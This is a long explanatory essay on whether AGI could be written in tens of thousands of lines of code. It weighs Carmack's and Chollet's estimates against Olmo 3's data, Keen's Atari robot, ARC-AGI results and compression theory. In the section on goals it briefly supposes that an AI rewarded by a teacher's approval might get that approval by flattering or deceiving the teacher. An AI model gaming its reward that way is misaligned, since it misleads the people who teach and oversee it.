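Such a library no longer has to take decades to write. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Nvidia wrote a library similar to PyTorch in about two months. People set the goals but did not review individual changes. The core has 63,543 lines, and the library trained three small models. However, some parts that were correct on their own made the whole system slow when they ran together. The agents also checked their work against PyTorch, so they still depended on the earlier programmers Menezes had in mind.

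| Program | Lines | What it does | What it needs underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt (Karpathy) | 200 | Trains a toy model and makes up names | Python |
| nanochat | 8,304 | Trains, tests and runs a small chatbot | Python and PyTorch |
| TorchTitan | 9,000 (core 7,000) | Trains large models on many GPUs | Python and PyTorch |
| DeepSpeed (TorchTitan) | 194,000 (core 94,000) | Trains large models on many GPUs | Python and PyTorch |
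| Megatron-LM (TorchTitan) | 269,000 (core 93,000) | Trains large models on many GPUs | Python and PyTorch |
| tinygrad (geohot) | 18,935 | Replaces PyTorch and the drivers for some GPUs | Python and LLVM |
| VibeTensor (Xu and colleagues) | 63,543 (core only) | Replaces part of PyTorch | Nvidia's GPU software |
| PyTorch (OpenNN) | 920,576 (compiled part only) | Provides fast arithmetic, gradients and much else | Drivers and an operating system |

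The right count depends on the claim. Microgpt's 200 lines are the best evidence of how simple the ideas behind language models are, because the file contains little else. Carmack's estimate leaves out libraries, so the fairest comparison is with nanochat and the production frameworks. They range from about 7,000 to 94,000 lines of core code, so his estimate of tens of thousands looks reasonable for a large language model. Chollet's 10,000 lines would be enough for nanochat or TorchTitan but not for the other two frameworks. The count Menezes wanted would suit someone who had to build everything from the bare chip up or check every line for security flaws.

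### Tesla's driving code

Programmers can also shorten a program by letting a network learn what they used to write by hand. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, is one example. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated version 12 in a live-streamed drive in August 2023. According to InsideEVs, he said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ for controlling the car, including explicit code for roundabouts, and version 12 had "basically none of that".

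42HOW's *End-to-End* reports that Tesla began giving version 12 to ordinary customers in January 2024. According to the release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. Tesla kept the hand-written commands for other roads until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla moved the car's driving behavior from lines of code into the network's weights, which changed how engineers could correct it. During Musk's demonstration, the car slowed down at a stop sign but did not stop completely. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driving software, said that only 0.5% of human drivers actually stop at such signs. A programmer could fix this fault in hand-written code by editing a rule, but to fix it in a network that imitates people, engineers have to find or make enough examples of drivers who stop.

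Tesla's example supports Carmack's view that learned skills need less code than hand-written ones. But the 300,000-line figure comes from Tesla, which has not published the length of the code that trains the network, so we don't know how many lines Tesla saved overall. City drivers using the new software still had to step in to prevent a serious error about once every 40 miles, compared with once every 21 miles with earlier versions, according to crowd-sourced data cited by Fortune.

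### Are today's models AGI?

If a language model already counts as AGI, somebody could test the estimates by counting its lines of code. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thinks GPT-6 Astra does. When the company announced the model in September 2026, he told reporters that people should decide for themselves whether it was AGI, but that "for me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Reaching AGI*).

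Brockman has an interest in saying so, but the abilities of recent models make his view easy to understand. Reece, a programmer, writes that within a year AI went from being a useful helper to writing better code than he can. *XStack*, from November 2026, measured these abilities more systematically, with ten checks that compared each rewritten program with the original while it was running. Among other things, the new version had to read the same stretches of text, calculate the same gradients and adjust the weights in the same way. An agent that passes has understood somebody else's machine-learning code well enough to rebuild it in another library, a kind of job companies pay skilled engineers to do. It is also some of the work that would be done by a universal remote worker, which is Carmack's eventual goal.

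If Brockman is right, Carmack's estimate is probably about right too. OpenAI has not published the code that trained GPT-6 Astra, but the core of each public framework for large models is under 100,000 lines. Chollet's limit would be harder to meet, since OpenAI's code would have to be nearly as compact as nanochat. The answer would also depend on what counts as learning code. A modern model practises on a great many tasks that programs set and mark, and these programs could easily be longer than the code that adjusts the weights. Carmack could call them teaching materials, like his games and virtual rooms, but counting them as part of the AGI might bring the total to millions of lines.

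Carmack and Chollet both require something that Brockman's standard may not. Carmack wanted a being that keeps learning throughout its life. The weights in microgpt stop changing once training ends, as they generally do in language models. These models can use information from the current conversation or saved notes, but doing so doesn't change their weights. GPT-6 Astra would fit Carmack's description only if it could keep acquiring new skills after its release, as a person does.

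Chollet asks how much practice a system needs on an unfamiliar task. The XStack results provide little evidence about this, because the models' training data almost certainly included vast amounts of PyTorch and JAX code. Karpathy's $800 nanochat model was trained on 38 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute, without sleeping, would need more than 200 years to read that much. Chollet might accept that much training to fill a knowledge base, but only if the model could then learn a new game or puzzle about as quickly as a person does.

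By these stricter standards, nanochat and the production frameworks may be only part of the program. The missing part could be short. A programmer could make microgpt keep learning after its training by adding a few lines that update the weights whenever it sees a new name. But neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new material, and nobody knows how much code a good solution would take. A solution added to nanochat could be about 1,700 lines long before the total passed Chollet's limit, or more than 40,000 before it passed 50,000 lines.

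## What do the estimates leave out?

Nanochat's 8,304 lines would do nothing without text to learn from and GPUs to run on. A working system also needs problems to practise on, rules for scoring its attempts, and settings such as how far to move the weights at each step. Carmack and Chollet leave all of this out of their counts. An omission weakens their claim only if someone has to specify the missing item separately, and some of these items follow from others.

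### What went into Olmo 3

Few companies publish everything that goes into a model, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, did so for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, the training and the cost. The larger model has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 GB at two bytes each.

Olmo first learned from 5.5 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person about 31,000 years to read without sleeping. About three-quarters of the text came from web pages, and most of the rest from academic documents and computer code. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) count four bytes per token, which makes 22 TB.

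Training Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ operations (6 × 32 billion weights × 5.5 trillion tokens), by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, which *UberWeb* (2026) also uses. Training and testing took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

The team then trained the model to reason through problems before answering, using 2.25 million worked answers, mostly generated by other AI models, and 104,869 practice problems. A program compared the model's maths answers with the correct ones, ran tests on its code, and checked whether its replies followed instructions such as a word limit. For ordinary conversation, another language model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, scored each reply between 0 and 1.

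The team found many of the settings by trial. To choose a learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, they trained on the worked answers with four values, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours on each. At $2 per GPU-hour, these trials cost about $74,000. A choice among four values carries only two bits of information, so settings like this add almost nothing to the length of a program, even though they are expensive to find.

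The table compares the size of these ingredients with that of a 10,000-line program. It assumes that text compresses to one bit per character, that each worked answer is 10,000 characters long and each practice problem 1,000, and that all the settings together take up 1 KB.

| Ingredient | Amount for Olmo 3 32B | Size | Multiple of 100 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10,000-line program, for comparison | | 100 KB | 1 |
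| Training text | 5.5 trillion tokens | 2.75 TB (22 TB uncompressed) | 27.5 million |
| Weights | 32 billion | 64 GB | 640,000 |
| Worked answers | 2.25 million | 2.8 GB | 28,000 |
| Practice problems | 104,869 | 13 MB | 130 |
| Model that marks conversation | 32 billion weights | 64 GB | 640,000 |
| Settings | Perhaps a few hundred numbers | 1 KB | 0.01 |
| Computing | 10²⁴ operations in the main stage, $2.75 million in all | None | None |

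Computing power doesn't add to a program's length, but it limits who can run the program. Olmo's computing bill would have been well within the $20 million that Carmack raised. But the report on Olmo 3 lists more than 60 authors, and much of the work it describes went into choosing data and testing models rather than writing learning code. This matters more for Carmack's hope that one person could build an AGI than for his estimate of how many lines of code it would need.

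### Code, data and weights

The weights are the easiest omission to defend, because anyone with Olmo's training code, its data and the seed for its random numbers could in principle recalculate them. Getting an exact copy would be hard in practice. The GPUs that generated answers during the practice stage received new weights partway through an answer, so small differences in timing affected what the model learned. But different weights would be fine if they worked as well.

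Computer scientists separate what a program contributes from what the data contribute with a two-part description length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives it as

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe a model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D to somebody who already has the model.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains the idea with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a weather record of 1,000 days, 900 dry and 100 wet, in no particular order. At one bit a day, the record takes 1,000 bits.

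She can do better by first sending a short program, say 50 bits long, that gives every day a 90% chance of being dry. A good code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an event of probability p, so a dry day now takes 0.152 bits and a wet day takes 3.32. The data take 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32 = 469 bits, and the total with the program is 519 bits.

Alice could instead send a program that learns the 90% for itself. It starts with equal chances of dry and wet, and after each day it sets the chance of a dry day to

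(dry days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2).

Bob runs the same program on the days he has already received, so his estimate always matches Alice's and she never has to send it. The 1,000 days now take 474 bits, about five more than before, because the program's early predictions are poor.

By the end, Bob also has the program's final estimate, 901/1,002, or 89.9%. This number is the program's only weight, and it follows from the program and the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, that this kind of code describes both the data and the final model to anyone who has the learning algorithm.

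The five extra bits are a rough measure of how much the program learned. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the corresponding excess for a neural network can put an upper limit on the description length of its weights, relative to the weights the algorithm tends to produce. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar calculation to estimate how much information a model absorbs from its data.

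So a fair description of Olmo 3 includes either the weights, or the code and data, because including all three would count the same information twice.

Whichever way we count, the code is a tiny part of the total. Most of the 2.75 TB of compressed text records the wording of particular documents, which the model's 64 GB of weights can't hold. But much of what the weights do hold is arbitrary, such as the French word for bread or the date of a battle, and no short program could work out such facts without being given them.

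An AGI's weights could take up much more space than Olmo's. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that today's models might need to grow by a factor of 500 or more to match the number of connections in the brain. Storing 100 trillion connections at two bytes each would take 200 TB. Carmack thought a computer would probably need far fewer connections, because brains are slow and sloppy and do many things that aren't important.

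### Would other data do as well?

The size of the data wouldn't count against Carmack's estimate if almost any rich data worked. If a fraction f of the available data collections would turn the program into a general intelligence, picking a suitable one takes about log₂(1/f) bits. If one collection in a thousand works, the choice takes about ten bits, much less than a line of code. If only one in 2^1,000,000 works, it takes a million bits, more than the 800,000 in the compressed program.

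Human childhoods suggest that f can be large for a good enough learner. Children in Peru and Japan see different places and hear different languages, but nearly all of them learn to talk and reason.

The evidence from Olmo 3 is more mixed. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept fewer than 4% of them after removing spam, non-English text, and duplicates. To choose the mixture of topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which would work best. In a test with billion-weight models, the chosen mixture improved the prediction of test answers by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, but worsened results on 13 of 54 tests. The natural mixture would probably have produced a similar but somewhat weaker model.

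The choice of worked answers mattered more. Adding one set of checked answers to a base collection raised a trial model's average score from 39.2 to 47.3, while replacing the collection's coding examples with a different set lowered it to 34.5. How the team used the answers also mattered. When they trained a later trial model to imitate answers from Qwen 3 32B, its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they then trained it to prefer those answers over worse ones from a much smaller model, its average rose to 72.9.

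The team had to discover all this by experiment, but the resulting filters and recipes would probably add only thousands of lines to a count. A stronger objection is that people wrote nearly all of the original text. A program that becomes intelligent only by reading what people wrote may be short partly because they have already done much of the thinking. A program that became intelligent by learning from raw video would be much better evidence that intelligence has a short description.

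### A year of video

Carmack thinks the right algorithm shouldn't need all the data online. In a conversation about his company, he argued that a one-year-old is clearly a conscious, intelligent being, and that a year of life is a billion video frames at 30 frames a second, which fits on a thumb drive.

A year has 31.5 million seconds, so 30 frames a second gives 946 million frames. A baby sleeps through more than half of them, so a billion is generous. Carmack is right that they fit on the drive if the drive is large and the picture quality is low. A 64 GB drive allows 68 bytes a frame, less than a tenth of the size of one of the digit reader's small grey images. A 1 TB drive allows about 1,060 bytes a frame, or roughly 250 kilobits a second, which is enough for a small, blurry video.

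At five megabits a second, a reasonable rate for high-definition video, the year would fill about 20 TB, nearly as much as Olmo's text before compression. So measured in bytes, a baby doesn't obviously learn from less data than a language model. It clearly learns from fewer words, since a child hears perhaps ten million in a year, while Olmo 3 was trained on about four trillion.

But the frames reach a brain that evolution has already prepared. Carmack himself puts the brain's share of our DNA at 40 MB, which is 400 times the size of a compressed 10,000-line program (100 KB). In the two-part formula, a longer program can make up for less data. So the example of the one-year-old suggests that a year of experience is enough for a 40 MB program, but we don't know how much a 100 KB program would need.

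A recording also leaves out most of what caregivers do. They notice what a baby is looking at and name it, hand over a toy when the baby reaches for it, and keep the baby away from the stairs. A learner that watches a video of somebody else's childhood can't find out what would have happened if it had reached for something different. Carmack's plans allow for this, since his games, virtual rooms and human teachers would all respond to the system, but the system then needs them as well as the frames on the drive.

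A one-year-old is also far from being a universal remote worker. By the age of 20, a person has lived through 19 billion frames, which would fill 20 TB even at the quality of the blurry video. Many of those frames show teachers and books, so an educated adult also depends on what other people have written. Carmack seems to accept this, because he told Dallas Innovates that he hoped to push "an entire lifetime of information and experience" through his system. His argument about frames is a good reason to think a toddler-level AGI could do without the internet, but a much weaker reason to think a system that can do an adult's job could.

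### Who fills Chollet's knowledge base?

Chollet addresses the problem of data by keeping knowledge in a store outside the 10,000 lines. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how short this can make a program look. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and estimate how much shorter that program gets when it can use the weights of an existing model. They count the program's text and any data inside it, but not its libraries.

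The three models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems after learning only to continue text. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 54 lines at 80 bits a line, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The best score the team got from a smaller Olmo model with random weights was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after the model had learned from text.

Nearly all of the 54-line program's ability at school maths is in the weights, so the line count leaves out most of what school maths takes. The same might be true of a 10,000-line program with a large knowledge base. The lines could be a general learner, or a small control program for a base that already contains most of the intelligence. To find out which, somebody would have to start the program with an empty base and see what it could learn.

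A program that copied its knowledge from a language model would depend on the terabytes of text used to train that model. Chollet seems to want the program to fill its knowledge base from its own experience instead. According to Summify, his company is trying to build systems that need much less data than deep learning and keep improving without human involvement.

Even an excellent learner would need a large base of facts to be useful. The Wikipedia and Wikibooks text that the Olmo team collected has 3.69 billion tokens, or about 15 GB. Compressed to one bit per character, it would take up 1.8 GB, which is still 18,000 times the size of the program. Better algorithms can shorten the parts that follow from general principles, but not arbitrary facts such as the names of towns' mayors. Anyone who wants to use the system has to supply the facts too, although this is not an objection to Chollet's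 definition of AGI.

### Goals

A learner can't discover what it should want by observing the world, as it can with facts. The program that Alice sent to Bob can learn from weather records how often it rains, but not whether to prefer rain, however many records it has.

Programmers can usually write down the goal of a game, as they did for each of the Atari games that Gato played. Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that many other activities are too murky for this, such as a strategy meeting attended by AI workers. He said the workers would have to be "rewarded on some internal level" for living in a way that is valuable to people. Somebody has to define that internal reward, and the definition fits within his estimate only if it is short.

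A short rule is enough when a computer can check the result. Olmo's maths rule, for example, gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to Summify, Chollet thinks AI coding agents have done so well largely because tests can show whether their code works.

The team had no such rule for conversation, so it used Qwen 3 32B as a judge. The judge is as large as the model it scored and was trained on about six times as much text. Olmo 3 was trained partly to produce replies that the judge would score highly, but a count of Olmo's training code would include only the few lines that call the judge.

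Developers also write goals in ordinary language. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that explains how its Claude models should act and why, and that it uses in training. Documents like this can be short. At six characters a word, 20,000 words take up 120 KB, or 15 KB if compressed to one bit a character, which is much less than a 10,000-line program.

But a written principle works only for a reader who already knows what words like "honest" and "harm" mean, just as a call to PyTorch works only on a computer that has PyTorch installed. Developers couldn't give the document to an untrained network and expect it to behave well, because the network would first have to learn those concepts from data.

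Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much information developers have to add after that. On a test of following precise instructions, their models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than ten million bits, or 1.25 MB. This is about 12 times the size of a compressed 10,000-line program. Somebody may find a shorter program that does as well, but the test covered only instructions where a computer can check the result, and good judgement in a strategy meeting could take much more information.

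Carmack might reply that teachers can supply the goals, as parents do. A programmer could make a teacher's approval the reward with a single line of code, but the system could then get approval by flattering or deceiving the teacher. Children can do this too, but they have innate drives, such as affection and sympathy, that the line of code would not provide. Nobody knows how long a better description of the goal would have to be, or how much of it programmers would have to write before the lessons began.

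## What have short programs achieved so far?

Carmack's company, Keen, has built a robot that learns to play Atari games. Chollet's company, Ndea, is developing a way to find short symbolic models of data, and others have already built small programs on similar principles. Many of these programs compete on Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are also used to test large AI models, so we can compare the two.

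### Keen's Atari robot

Carmack described the robot in 2025 at Upper Bound, an annual AI conference in Edmonton. According to the host Amii's page for the talk, *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he thinks AI researchers are too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations. In an ordinary experiment, the simulated game stops while the program decides what to do, and researchers often run many copies at once to collect experience faster. A person has only one stream of experience, and events continue while they decide.

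The slides for the talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, list six researchers. One is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Carmack had ruled out language models because they "can know everything without learning anything". He listed his missteps, including working at too low a level, putting off larger experiments for too long, and starting with the Sega Master System instead of the Atari, which researchers had studied for years.

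A camera films the game screen, a laptop with one GPU chooses an action on every fourth frame, and three motors move the joystick. At 60 frames a second, the laptop chooses 15 actions a second. The program learns while it plays.

One successful method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one. Suppose the program predicts 10 more points, then scores 1 and predicts 12 more. The first prediction should have been 13, so the program raises it part of the way to 13. After many thousands of such corrections, it can recognise situations that lead to points much later.

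The camera, the computer and the motors all add delay, and Carmack found that the total was close to a person's reaction time. If the delay is a fifth of a second, a push on the joystick takes effect 12 frames after the picture that prompted it. Temporal-difference learning still worked with this delay, but the programs that performed best in simulations did badly. Some of them predict what will happen next from the action they have just chosen, and these predictions go wrong if the screen is still showing the results of earlier actions.

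The robot achieved "decent learning in a few hours of experience", and Carmack thought human-level play looked feasible. Reading the score from the screen was the trickiest part, so the team built a box that runs the game and shows the score in a form the computer can easily read. This gave the program a ready-made reward, whereas Carmack hopes an AGI will need only something like curiosity.

Keen's team has since published the design in *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026). The system costs under $1,000 to build and has run for weeks without a mechanical failure, the team reports. They also found that a program could play much worse if conditions changed even slightly after it had stopped learning. This is good evidence for Carmack's view that a useful system has to keep learning, at least if it controls a robot.

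Carmack's slides describe what doesn't work yet. Learning several games one after another is much harder than learning them all at once. Existing programs don't start a new game sensibly, even after playing others for years of simulated time. Gato, DeepMind's multi-game model, learned a new game better from scratch than by building on the games it already knew.

To measure progress, he suggested a test in which a program plays eight games in each of three rounds, spending 400,000 frames on each game per round. Each turn would last just under two hours, and the whole test about 44 hours. Only the last round would count, so a program that forgot the first game while learning the other seven would score poorly.

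He promised to release the robot's design and software but didn't say how long the learning code was. Its length would be weak evidence about AGI, because the toddler-like system he described in 2022 would apply what it learned in one game to the next, and he says this is one of the unsolved problems. He also asked whether neural networks are the right approach, so the handful of missing insights he bet on in 2022 were apparently still missing three years later.

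### Symbolic descent

Chollet calls Ndea's method symbolic descent. Training a neural network amounts to fitting a very flexible curve to data. Chollet wants to replace the curve with the smallest symbolic model that explains the same data.

A dropped stone falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 metres in two and 44.1 metres in three. A neural network with a few hundred weights can match all three distances and still be badly wrong about the distance after ten seconds, because many curves pass through the same three points. The formula d = 4.9t², which contains one number and a few symbols, also matches them, and it predicts 490 metres after ten seconds, which is right if we ignore air resistance.

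Finding the formula is harder than fitting the curve. Training a network can follow gradients, but a list of symbols has nothing halfway between t² and t³, so the system has to search. It needs some way to tell which partial formulas are promising, and Chollet's earlier plan used a neural network for this.

Ndea has not yet shown how well symbolic descent works on Chollet's own benchmarks, the ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, lists AI models' scores in *Results*, which has no entry from Ndea between June and November 2026. Evidence about the idea therefore has to come from programs that other people have built.

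### An ARC-AGI puzzle

A puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule behind them and apply it to a new grid.

Suppose the first grid has coloured squares scattered across it. In the second grid, they have all fallen to the bottom, and the tallest pile has turned red. If the tallest pile is on the left, the rule might instead be to turn the left-hand pile red. A second pair of grids, with the tallest pile in the middle, rules this out. The solver needs to understand falling, height and comparison, but no facts about the world.

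A good rule is also a short description. For three pairs of 10 × 10 grids in ten colours, listing every square of the three second grids takes 300 × 3.32 = 997 bits. If a solver has a list of 100 instructions, including "drop everything" and "turn the tallest pile red", choosing two of them takes only 13 bits. But if the list has no instruction for falling, the solver must assemble one from simpler instructions, which makes the program longer and much harder to find. The solver's designer therefore has a strong reason to put the right instructions in the list beforehand.

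One early solver had about 7,000 lines of code, largely hand-written image transformations that it tried in different combinations, and it solved 20% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It was well under Chollet's figure of 10,000 lines, but most of its code contained knowledge about coloured grids. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each puzzle.

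### AlexNot

Case and Danger present AlexNot, a more sophisticated program searcher with no neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot generates candidate programs, varies the better ones and favours those that are short and make few errors. Built-in pattern-matchers guide the search. For example, if the second grids contained the same shapes as the first in new colours, a matcher could make the search try a recolouring instruction first.

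AlexNot keeps several programs that fit the data and gives them different weights, so its answer is a small, practical version of the mixture Solomonoff proposed.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, or 13.33%. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. The three best entries in the 2025 ARC Prize contest scored between 12.64% and 24.03%, and the winner cost about 20 cents a puzzle, some 5,700 times as much. The comparison slightly favors AlexNot because anyone can study the public puzzles while writing a program, whereas the contest used hidden ones.

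Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the 2025 winner. NVIDIA, whose researchers built NVARC, describes it as a fine-tuned model with four billion weights. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. AlexNot had apparently found rules that NVARC missed.

Although the program uses little computing, giving it more may not be enough for it to catch up. If each extra bit of program length doubles the search, 5,700 times as much computing reaches programs only about 12 bits longer, which is slightly less than two more instructions from a list of 100. AlexNot's search is guided, so it may do better than this, but a better guide would probably help it more than extra computing.

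A second version, AlexNot-ODE, searches for equations that describe how something changes over time. It rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a small number of noisy measurements. This is close to what Chollet wants from symbolic descent, and it shows that the general method works on more than coloured grids. However, people had to adapt the system to the new task. An AGI would have to adapt itself to unfamiliar kinds of problems, and nobody has shown that a search system like this can do so.

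The two researchers call AlexNot a proof of concept and say that AI should not go back to using symbols alone.

### Very small neural networks

Other researchers have kept neural networks but made them tiny. ARC Prize (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It stores a draft answer and a set of working notes, both as numbers. At each step it revises the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then uses the notes to improve the draft. It can take up to 16 steps.

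The network uses the same weights repeatedly, much as a loop in a program reruns the same few lines, so it can do a lot of calculation without a long description. At two bytes each, its weights take up 14 MB, less than 1/4,000 of the space Olmo 3's take up.

CompressARC has 76,000 weights, about a ninth as many as the digit reader, and starts with random weights for every puzzle. Training adjusts the network to give the shortest combined description of the puzzle and the network itself, which is the minimum description length principle that Chollet relies on. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes each on one GPU, but only about 4% in ARC-AGI-2. This is probably the purest evidence for the principle because the network never learned from other puzzles, although its designers did choose a network suited to grids.

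The Tiny Recursive Model and its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, got attention for their unusual designs, but the designs may not matter much. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the usual type of network behind language models, for an hour and a half on one GPU. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, which Vakde says matches the scores of both recursive models.

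Vakde's network learned from about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples in the test puzzles but not their answers. Vakde points out that every concept in the test also appears in the training puzzles. So neither the network nor the 7,000-line solver had to discover which concepts mattered by looking at the world. The network got its knowledge of grids from data chosen to contain it, and the solver got it from its author.

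Small networks have since improved a good deal. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The model has about 11 times as many weights as the Tiny Recursive Model and scored more than four times as high. It is still far smaller than any language model that could hold a conversation.

### What the large models score

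Large models now solve nearly all of these puzzles. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. In the 2026 contest, where systems had to run offline on limited hardware, the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, according to Faisal, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, in which several copies of a language model with 176 billion weights each write programs to transform the grids and test them on the examples. Another agent then checks and revises the results. To fit the model on the contest's hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits a weight. The system scored 87.22%, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices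 rather than any single idea.

Its run took twelve hours on four GPUs. If a GPU costs $1 an hour and there are 240 puzzles, that is 20 cents a puzzle, the same as NVARC cost in 2025.

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost or computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot (Case and Danger) | None | Not reported | 13.33% | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| CompressARC (ARC Prize) | 76,000 | 20% | About 4% | 20 minutes a puzzle on one GPU |
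| Tiny Recursive Model (ARC Prize) | 7 million | 45% | 8% | Not reported |
| Small transformer (Vakde) | Not reported | 44% | 7% | 67 cents |
| NVARC (ARC Prize) | 4 billion | Not reported | 24.03% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| Offline agents (Frieder) | 176 billion before compression | Not reported | 87.22% | About $0.20 a puzzle, estimated |
| GPT-6.2 (ARC Prize) | Not published | 98.5% | 95.8% | Not reported |

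The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so gaps of a few points mean little. The large models may also have benefited from seeing similar puzzles during training. In 2025, ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. Exposure to ARC during training has probably helped such models, though ARC Prize couldn't say how much.

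### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, are a better test of learning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the player sees only a 64 × 64 grid of squares in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. To score 100%, the player must finish every level at least as efficiently as people playing for the first time.

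The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026 and 7.78% by July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, in a run that cost about $19,000, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. After extensive training, a large model can therefore learn this kind of game as quickly as people can, which is much of what Chollet asks of an AGI.

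The score depends heavily on the harness, the code that passes information between the game and the model. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this harness, at a cost of $26,000. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. This cost less because the model finished the games in fewer actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes had a similar effect for GPT-5.6.

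Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program. Suppose a blue square moves right when the player presses a certain key. The model writes that rule down, predicts what the next press will do and compares the prediction with the screen. If the square stops at a grey block, the model adds a rule about walls. Once the program predicts the game well, the model can use it to plan without taking actions in the game itself. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it, although games with low scores got a second attempt at a higher setting.

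These results support half of Chollet's idea. Short symbolic models seem to be a very good way to understand an unfamiliar game, and GPT-6 Astra also described games with compact logical rules and its own shorthand. A modest amount of code around a model can also improve its results enormously. But the system that finds the short models has billions of weights. Its knowledge of walls, keys and programming came from training, and the harness would accomplish nothing if it called a network with random weights.

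More elaborate code doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry in an early round of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, built around a language model with 31 billion weights. Its author had written extra code to generate several possible actions, score them and choose between them, but the best run had all of that code switched off.

ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3 even with the standard harness, according to Faisal. Anthropic presumably trains both models with much of the same code, so most of their gap on ARC-AGI-3 must come from the size of the networks and what they learned. The small programs that did respectably on grid puzzles have not yet been shown to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games at all.

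## Is a short program easy to find?

Carmack argues that because the code for AGI is short, one person could conceivably write it. This is reasonable as a claim about typing and debugging. A programmer who finishes 50 lines a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to write 50,000 lines, and less than a year to write Chollet's 10,000.

But that programmer has to know what to write. Carmack himself said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the big AI labs can all implement each other's work within a month or two of an announcement. If rivals can copy in two months what took the inventors years to find, writing the code is a small part of the job, and the program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

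### How many programs there are

A 10,000-line program compressed to 100 KB is a string of 800,000 bits. There are 2^800,000 such strings, a number with 240,824 digits. Many of them might work, since the same program can be written in countless ways. But even if 2^400,000 of them were AGIs, a random guess would have one chance in 2^400,000 of finding one. Cutting the program to 1,000 lines leaves 2^80,000 strings, which is still far too many to search. Levin search could take longer than the age of the universe to find even a single line.

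Researchers still find programs because they start with one that partly works, change something and measure the result, rather than guessing whole programs. A thief may have to try all ten billion settings of a lock with ten dials of ten digits if nothing shows when a single dial is right. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs at most 100 tries.

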